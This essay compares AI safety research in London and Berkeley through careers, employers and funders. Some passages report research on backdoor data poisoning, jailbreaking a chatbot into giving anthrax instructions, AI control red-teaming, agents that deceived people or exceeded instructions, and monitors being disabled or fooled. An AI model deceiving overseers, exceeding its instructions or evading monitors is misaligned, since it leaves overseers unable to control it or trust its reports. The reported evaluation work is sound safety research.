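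The office then seems to have disappeared from AISI's plans. *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, which AISI published in November 2024, doesn't mention it, and neither does AISI's current description of itself. An AISI job advertisement with a June 2026 deadline, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, offers a desk in London or, in some cases, in one of six other British cities and towns. The office probably never became an important place for research, though this evidence doesn't prove that the government cancelled it.

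AISI has grown without any visible base in California. If its office there had grown too, its evaluators would have worked on both sides of the Atlantic, and evaluations would look less like a London activity.

### Companies with researchers in both places

Researchers at large companies can change cities without changing jobs. Anthropic and OpenAI have offices in London, and Google DeepMind has staff in California. But an office in a city isn't proof that a company does research there, because companies also need engineers and salespeople abroad.

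Anthropic does some interpretability work in London. Arthur Conmy, an Anthropic researcher who mentors MATS fellows there, wants to find out which interpretability techniques work on real safety problems. According to MATS, this can mean creating benchmarks and comparing new methods with simple ones. Contrary to the stereotype, Google DeepMind has at least one governance researcher in the Bay Area, though one researcher is little evidence about a whole office.

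### What people take with them when they move

Conmy has moved between the two communities several times. He was a MATS fellow, worked at Redwood Research in Berkeley and at Google DeepMind, and then joined Anthropic. He lists both interpretability and AI control, Redwood's speciality, among his subjects. These job changes don't show exactly when he lived where, but his interests fit organisations in both places.

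Jade Leung led the governance team at OpenAI, a Californian company, before joining AISI, part of the British government. In September 2026, the Cabinet Office made her AISI's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. She has worked on AI governance in both countries, although in her earlier job as AISI's chief technology officer she was also involved in testing models.

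Geoffrey Irving has moved in both directions. He brought his work on debate from OpenAI to London and later helped found Resolution in Berkeley. When he left London, researchers there were still working on debate.

All three researchers seem to have carried interests from one employer to the next. But their careers are easy to follow partly because they are prominent and successful. Someone who moved to London and took up a completely new subject, or left the field, would be harder to find.

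### Research across the Atlantic

People can also work together without moving. The AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic carried out what AISI called the largest study so far of backdoor data poisoning, in which someone plants material in a model's training data so that the model later misbehaves when it is given a particular trigger. It found that even tiny amounts of corrupted data could affect the finished model. Apollo's work with OpenAI on training models not to scheme was another collaboration between London and San Francisco.

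AISI also has links with Berkeley itself. In a 2026 advertisement for a team that studies whether models recognise tests or hide their reasoning, AISI told applicants that they might work with METR and FAR.AI, both in Berkeley. It also counted training at MATS as useful experience.

Joint papers would be a reasonable way to measure these ties, but a count would need to record where each author works, since Anthropic and AISI staff might have written a joint paper entirely in London. It would also need a comparison with other cities. If 20% of London's safety papers had a co-author in the Bay Area, this would suggest an unusually close tie only if far fewer had one in, say, Boston or Toronto.

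Governments can interrupt this work. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* refers to reports that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. In a letter that month, AISI said that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model. Until AISI regained access, METR could in principle have studied a model that its colleagues in London couldn't.

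### What keeps people where they are?

For MATS fellows, Berkeley and London are almost one community. MATS pays them $1,600 a week and covers their travel and housing in either city, so they have little financial reason to prefer one. But MATS helps only with American visas, so London is a fallback only for people who can enter the UK without its help. Fellows on a J-1, the American visa that MATS provides, also have to take part full-time, so anyone with a visa problem who needs shorter hours has to work remotely or from the UK.

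Even so, many fellows think the jobs are in the Bay Area. In the survey at the end of the 2024 extension, between 30% and 50% of respondents worried about visas and location, including a lack of opportunities outside the Bay Area. Only 16 people replied, most of them at LISA, so this may be as few as five people. They still worried about being unable to work in California after spending months in London.

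Permanent jobs restrict movement more. The AISI post required three days a week in the office and allowed only occasional remote work from abroad. New staff must pass a basic security check, and AISI strongly prefers candidates eligible for a stricter counter-terrorism check. *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, an AI-written listing for another AISI job, says the stricter check typically requires at least two years' residence in the UK. A researcher who has just arrived from Berkeley would therefore be at a disadvantage.

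AISI accepts applications from people of any nationality. Xander Davies, an American, leads its team that tries to break through models' safeguards. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that he joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

He may have given up some money to do so. Most AISI offers are between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, and the advertised job would probably pay £85,000 to £95,000. That is a high salary for a British civil servant, but large AI companies can usually pay much more. Pay therefore probably draws people to companies in San Francisco, or to their London offices, more than to Berkeley, where many safety organisations are non-profits.

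Family and other personal reasons also affect where people work. Irving gave family reasons for returning to the Bay Area, and some MATS fellows worked remotely for personal reasons. A few of these fellows were already in the United States but preferred not to work in Berkeley.

### Does movement make the cities more alike?

People who move between London and Berkeley could make the two cities' research more similar by bringing their topics with them, or less similar if those who like evaluations choose London and those who like theory choose Berkeley. The number of people who move doesn't show which effect is stronger.

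The same number of moves between the two cities can narrow or widen the gap between them, depending on who moves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that London has 60 evaluators and 40 theorists, and Berkeley has 40 evaluators and 60 theorists. If ten people chosen at random leave each city for the other, London will lose about six evaluators and gain about four, so it will have about 58 and Berkeley about 42. The gap will shrink from 20 evaluators to about 16. If instead ten theorists move from London to Berkeley and ten evaluators move from Berkeley to London, London will have 70 evaluators and Berkeley 30, and the gap will double to 40.

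Much of the movement through MATS looks more like the first case. A fellow who goes to London because of a visa, or because MATS holds its extension there, hasn't chosen the city for its research agenda and may well bring a project from a Berkeley mentor. MATS is also large enough that even if only a minority of its fellows change cities, they could easily outnumber the senior researchers who do.

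Some researchers do sort themselves between the two cities by subject. Fellows often choose London to be near a particular mentor, which also brings them to where that mentor's subject is studied. Davies chose a job testing safeguards in London over a technology job in San Francisco, though his reasons may have had nothing to do with where other evaluators worked.

Resolution is the clearest example of senior researchers sorting themselves between the cities by agenda. When theorists left AISI to join it, London's alignment research became less theoretical and Berkeley's more so. But Irving also had family reasons for moving, and some of Resolution's researchers still work remotely from London. The evidence slightly favours the view that movement blurs the differences between the two cities, mainly because so many junior researchers move for practical reasons. In a small field such as alignment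 theory, however, a few senior people moving together can have more effect than all those junior moves.

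## Do employers and funders explain the differences that remain?

London and Berkeley have very different sets of safety employers. According to 2025 staff estimates, Google DeepMind and AISI employ more than half of London's safety staff and nearly three-quarters of its technical staff. METR, Berkeley's largest employer, has 28% of the city's total, and the rest work at seven smaller non-profits and two university groups. Berkeley's mix of employers may soon look more like London's, because Resolution planned at its launch to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

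### Working for a company

Irving thinks some research is easiest to do inside a company. In *Reflections on AISI*, he gives the examples of work that needs full access to the internals of the newest models, and large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for succeeding at tasks. This may help explain why London's best-known interpretability team is at Google DeepMind and one of the Bay Area's is at Anthropic.

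Outsiders have more reason to choose research that doesn't need such access. OpenAI gave AISI's Alignment Project $7.5 million and said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it wanted to support "conceptual approaches that can be pursued outside of frontier labs". This may lead to more conceptual work in Berkeley, which has many independent groups and no large AI company. But access can't be the whole explanation, because METR and Redwood are independent and mostly run experiments, while DeepMind pays people to study debate and the theory of incentives.

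Companies also control what their researchers publish. In April 2025, seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times that stricter vetting had made it harder to publish, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reported that the rules included a six-month embargo on some papers and required several approvals. The company wanted to keep its competitive advantage, so the rules probably affect most safety research less than they affect work that would help its rivals. DeepMind's interpretability team has still published results that made its own earlier approach look disappointing.

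Resolution's founders could have joined an AI company, which would have given them better access to models. They said they stayed independent because they could warn people more loudly from outside if they found only obstacles to alignment, and because they feared a "pull to uniformity", in which urgent work on current models crowds out other approaches. DeepMind's theorists are a counterexample to this crowding out, though there are few of them. The founders were also recruiting and raising money, so they had an interest in arguing for independence.

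### Working for the government

AISI receives £66 million a year and has priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. Its researchers therefore don't need to apply for a new grant every year or two, but they need to produce work that officials can use. Within days of arriving, Irving was helping to word the Seoul Commitments, which AI companies made at an international summit in 2024.

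How AISI studies a risk depends on whether companies already have defences against it. Companies have defences against misuse, so AISI tries to break them. The Indian Express describes AISI staff using an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave them instructions for making anthrax. No company had defences against loss of control when AISI began its research on AI control, so one team of researchers simulated the defences and another attacked them.

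The public mandate therefore allows work on risks that haven't appeared yet. Irving also recalls that AISI gained more freedom as it produced results, which suggests that a government may be less patient with a team that goes several years without any. However, AISI supported a group of alignment theorists, and their departure in 2026 isn't good evidence that it had lost patience with them. Irving, for one, called AISI his favourite job to date.

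Not every government institute has this much freedom or money. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will receive about $10 million this year, roughly a ninth of AISI's annual budget. Employer type can explain why AISI works on secret national security questions, but AISI is large because the British government chose to pay for a large institute.

### Living on grants

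Non-profits can choose unusual topics if someone will fund them for long enough. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, offered typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years in its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance. A small group with a two-year grant takes a risk if it chooses a problem that might need five years. Applicants could be anywhere in the world, but the foundation warned that charities outside the United States might need extra checks. This is a slight disadvantage for London, although a British group with an American parent charity, such as GovAI, may avoid it.

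Some funders are much more patient and accept terms that few employers would. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes its largest grant, which has a base of $108 million. The other $52 million depends on how well the organisation hires and how much computing power it needs, not on proving a theorem by a certain date. The founders had already acknowledged that all of their research bets could fail.

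A non-profit's leaders, as well as its donors, can lose patience with slow research. MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team because its leaders no longer expected significant results in time. Knowing only that MIRI is a non-profit would not have been enough to predict this, since a non-profit with different leaders might have kept the team.

A non-profit may also turn down money to protect its independence. METR takes no payment from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones, though it does use free access to their models. Barnes, METR's founder, says METR has to compete with AI companies for staff, because it needs people who understand how those companies train their models and how they argue that the models are safe. Hiring such people makes METR's work expensive for a charity, and probably keeps it close to the problems that companies face.

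Universities should in theory be the most tolerant of slow research, because tenured academics don't need to produce results by a deadline. But CHAI, Berkeley's best-known university centre for AI safety, has also relied on donors. By June 2022 it had received nearly $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum, as well as $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy. Its situation may therefore have been more like a Berkeley non-profit's than its place in a university would imply.

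### Who pays for research in each city?

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it said it expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It had committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025.

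The digest *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates how much other funders give, mostly from public information. By its estimates, Coefficient Giving provided about three-quarters of the philanthropic money for AI safety in 2025 and will provide a little over half in 2026. The digest expects Longview Philanthropy to give $350 million this year and the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in 2025, to give $250 million. Some of these sums overlap because funders give money to one another.

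The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mostly distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, is much smaller. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommended grants. About $29 million of this was for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

*Recent funding by recipient and city*

| Recipient | City | Funder | Amount |
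|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | London | UK government | £66 million a year |
| Resolution | Berkeley, with some remote staff | Coefficient Giving | $108 million, plus up to $52 million |
| Redwood Research | Berkeley | Coefficient Giving | Over $70 million for two years |
| AI Futures Project | Berkeley | SFF | $2.04 million |
| MIRI | Berkeley | SFF | $1.61 million |
| Palisade Research | Berkeley | SFF | $1.13 million |
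| FAR.AI | Berkeley | SFF | $0.92 million |
| GovAI | London | SFF | $0.76 million |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | London | SFF | $0.57 million |
| METR | Berkeley | SFF | $0.55 million |

The SFF grants in the table come to about $6.2 million for Berkeley and $1.3 million for London, although the two cities had almost the same number of non-profit staff on the 2025 estimates. SFF offered over half of each city's total as matching pledges, which it pays only if other donors also give. The table can't show whether SFF prefers Berkeley, because fewer London groups may have applied.

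SFF provided only a small part of FAR.AI's funding. The organisation secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025, with Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences among its main supporters, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

The largest sums for safety research in London come from the British government and Google. At the exchange rate The Indian Express used, AISI's annual budget is about $88 million, so Resolution's full grant would fund AISI for nearly two years. Google DeepMind doesn't seem to publish what it spends on safety research in London. Salaries alone would understate the amount, because its researchers also use the company's computers and models.

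### Can a funder's taste explain the difference?

Coefficient Giving funds work in both cities, so its preferences alone can't explain the difference between them. In January 2025 it gave £845,790 to ARENA, a programme at LISA that teaches engineering skills for alignment research, according to a grant record reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*. Its large Berkeley grants also support different kinds of research, since Resolution does a lot of theory while Redwood runs experiments on AI control.

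However, a funder with no preference between the cities can widen an existing gap. In the earlier invented example, London has 60 evaluators and 40 theorists, and Berkeley has the reverse. If the funder pays for the larger group in each city to double, evaluators will rise from 60% to 75% of London's researchers and fall from 40% to 25% of Berkeley's. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to expand, so it could widen the gap in this way without preferring either city.

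Resolution seems to have set its research agenda before it was funded. When it launched, its founders described their research plans and said they hoped to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million. Funding from Coefficient Giving then made it possible to carry out those plans on a very large scale. But the foundation also tries to create organisations that it thinks should exist, and it approved $10 million for a new institute for mathematicians only 12 days after first talking to the founder. In such cases, the funder may have more influence over what people study.

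SFF's grants depend on several people's tastes. In 2025, twelve recommenders estimated how much good extra money would do at each applicant, and Tallinn specified how much to rely on each recommender. Software combined their answers, and Tallinn could make some final changes. Two of the six recommenders in the main track, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were from MIRI, Berkeley's oldest AI safety organisation. But that track recommended only $46,000 of MIRI's $1.61 million, and recommenders in a separate track on freedom recommended the rest.

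SFF also recommended nearly $1 million for three small agent foundations groups: AFFINE, Vanessa Kosoy's CORAL and the Eisenstat Research Program. AFFINE and Kosoy aren't tied to Berkeley, so a funder can keep this kind of research going outside Berkeley.

Some funders also support work on the other side of the Atlantic. AISI is one of METR's donors, OpenAI has helped fund AISI's Alignment Project, and the project awarded its first grants in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

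Funders may have more influence over how organisations divide up a subject. The Audacious Project, which pools money from several donors, supported both METR and the research institute RAND in 2024. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), METR would use its share to test whether AI systems could act autonomously, while RAND's parallel work was mainly about misuse. This may be one reason why METR has no misuse programme comparable to AISI's. METR was already working on autonomous agents before it received the money, so the funding did not create its interest in autonomy.

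### METR and Apollo as a test

Employer type does not determine a research agenda. Before 2026, METR and Apollo were both independent non-profits that evaluated advanced models, but METR became known for measuring the length of tasks that models could complete, and Apollo for testing whether models scheme. Their founders had chosen different questions, and their non-profit status left them free to do so.

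In January 2026 Apollo Research announced that it was changing from a non-profit to a public benefit corporation, a company that can take investment while committing itself to a public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It said that demand for its work was growing quickly and that it would struggle to meet that demand as a non-profit. It kept a research programme with some philanthropic support, created a separate team to build products and raised money from investors, including Macroscopic Ventures, which also donates to AI safety.

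METR and Apollo became less alike as organisations, but their research subjects became more similar. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR asked what the agents could do, whether they would attempt harmful actions, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It found that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions when a task was hard. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agents that had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power.

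METR also tested monitors, the systems that companies use to catch misbehaving agents. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic took the place of an AI model and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. METR still thought this would be very hard for current models. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

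According to *Apollo Update May 2026*, a new team at Apollo Research is building monitors that detect when coding agents leak secrets or act beyond their instructions, and is turning them into a product. Apollo's researchers who study scheming mainly want to know whether future models will have misaligned preferences and whether training can remove them, and they have made evaluations their second priority. Apollo's governance staff planned to spend much of 2026 on automated AI research, which is also a major concern at METR.

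The two organisations still differ in method and in what they do with their findings. METR gave little weight to tests of models' tendencies or to artificial demonstrations of misalignment, whereas Apollo continues to run evaluation campaigns. As one would expect, Apollo, which has investors, sells monitoring tools, and METR, which refuses payment from AI companies, publishes independent assessments. Funding therefore seems to affect what each organisation produces more than what it studies.

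Both organisations probably became interested in monitoring because AI companies now use many agents internally, which gives both evaluators real misbehaviour to study. Neither the city nor the legal form explains this shared interest. But this comparison covers only two organisations, which may also have influenced each other.

### What non-profits show about governance

According to the staff estimates, about 79% of staff at London's non-profits worked on governance or advocacy in 2025 (70 of 89), compared with 11% at Berkeley's non-profits (10 of 91). This gap is wider than the one for all safety staff, so London's government institute alone doesn't explain the city's lean towards governance.

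One possible reason is that AISI and Google DeepMind hire many of the technical researchers who might otherwise start or join non-profits in London. If so, employers could affect the city's non-profits without paying them. GovAI's move from Oxford also explains part of the difference, because it accounts for 40 of the 70 staff. Without it, the London share would still be 61%.

London's lean towards governance therefore extends across several employers, whereas any lean towards evaluations seems to depend on AISI alone.

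### Founders and early arrivals

Founders may choose a city because it already has the people they need. When Fox and colleagues announced LISA, they argued that London had many researchers and engineers who wanted to work on AI safety but couldn't or wouldn't move to the Bay Area, for reasons including visas, partners, family and culture. Their argument explains why London needed an office better than why anyone there would prefer evaluations to theory.

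LISA's founders expected AISI to concentrate on evaluations, and wanted their own centre to host more fundamental research. They argued that industry didn't support many research agendas and that nobody knew which would turn out to be useful. A large employer can therefore encourage others nearby to work on something different, which would make the city's research more varied.

The first organisations to arrive can also influence who joins later. LISA's advisory board, which included Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo, helped choose new members and residents. The criteria included research ability and cultural fit, so the first organisations could have favoured people like themselves. But LISA also planned to support many agendas and guard against groupthink, and nobody seems to have published a list of rejected applicants.

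DeepMind probably had a larger effect on London. It had been hiring AI researchers there for 13 years when the government created AISI, so the new institute could recruit experienced people without asking them to move abroad. Irving came from DeepMind, as did Pawan Mudigonda, one of AISI's current research directors. DeepMind may therefore have made it easier to staff a large evaluation institute in London, even though the company's best-known safety work is in other areas.

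It is often hard to tell whether an organization adopted a research agenda because of someone it hired, or hired that person because of the agenda. Chris Summerfield, another research director at AISI, leads a laboratory at Oxford that studies how people process information. His background suits AISI's work on how AI influences people's views. He may have encouraged AISI to do more of this work, or AISI may have hired him because it already wanted to.

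Berkeley has the same problem. MIRI valued being near the university's mathematicians, but it was already interested in mathematics when it moved into its Berkeley office. More than a decade later, Resolution became the city's largest alignment theory effort. Its founders wanted talented researchers to work together in one building, a reason that applies to almost any city, and Irving was returning to the Bay Area for his family. Berkeley's theoretical tradition may have helped attract the others, but Resolution might have started in another city if Irving's family had lived there.

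### Separating the employer from the city

The best way to separate an employer's effect from a city's is to compare people who work for the same employer in different places. Apollo is recruiting researchers to study scheming and monitoring in both London and San Francisco, and Resolution has remote staff in London who share a research programme with colleagues in Berkeley. In both organisations, the employer seems to matter more than the location, though this is partly because people who want to study something else are unlikely to apply.

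AISI is the hardest case because nobody can tell how much of its agenda comes from being part of a government and how much from being in London. Berkeley has no government institute to compare it with, and London has no other. The San Francisco office that AISI announced in 2024 would have been a useful test. If its researchers had chosen the same topics as their colleagues in London, the employer would have been the better explanation.
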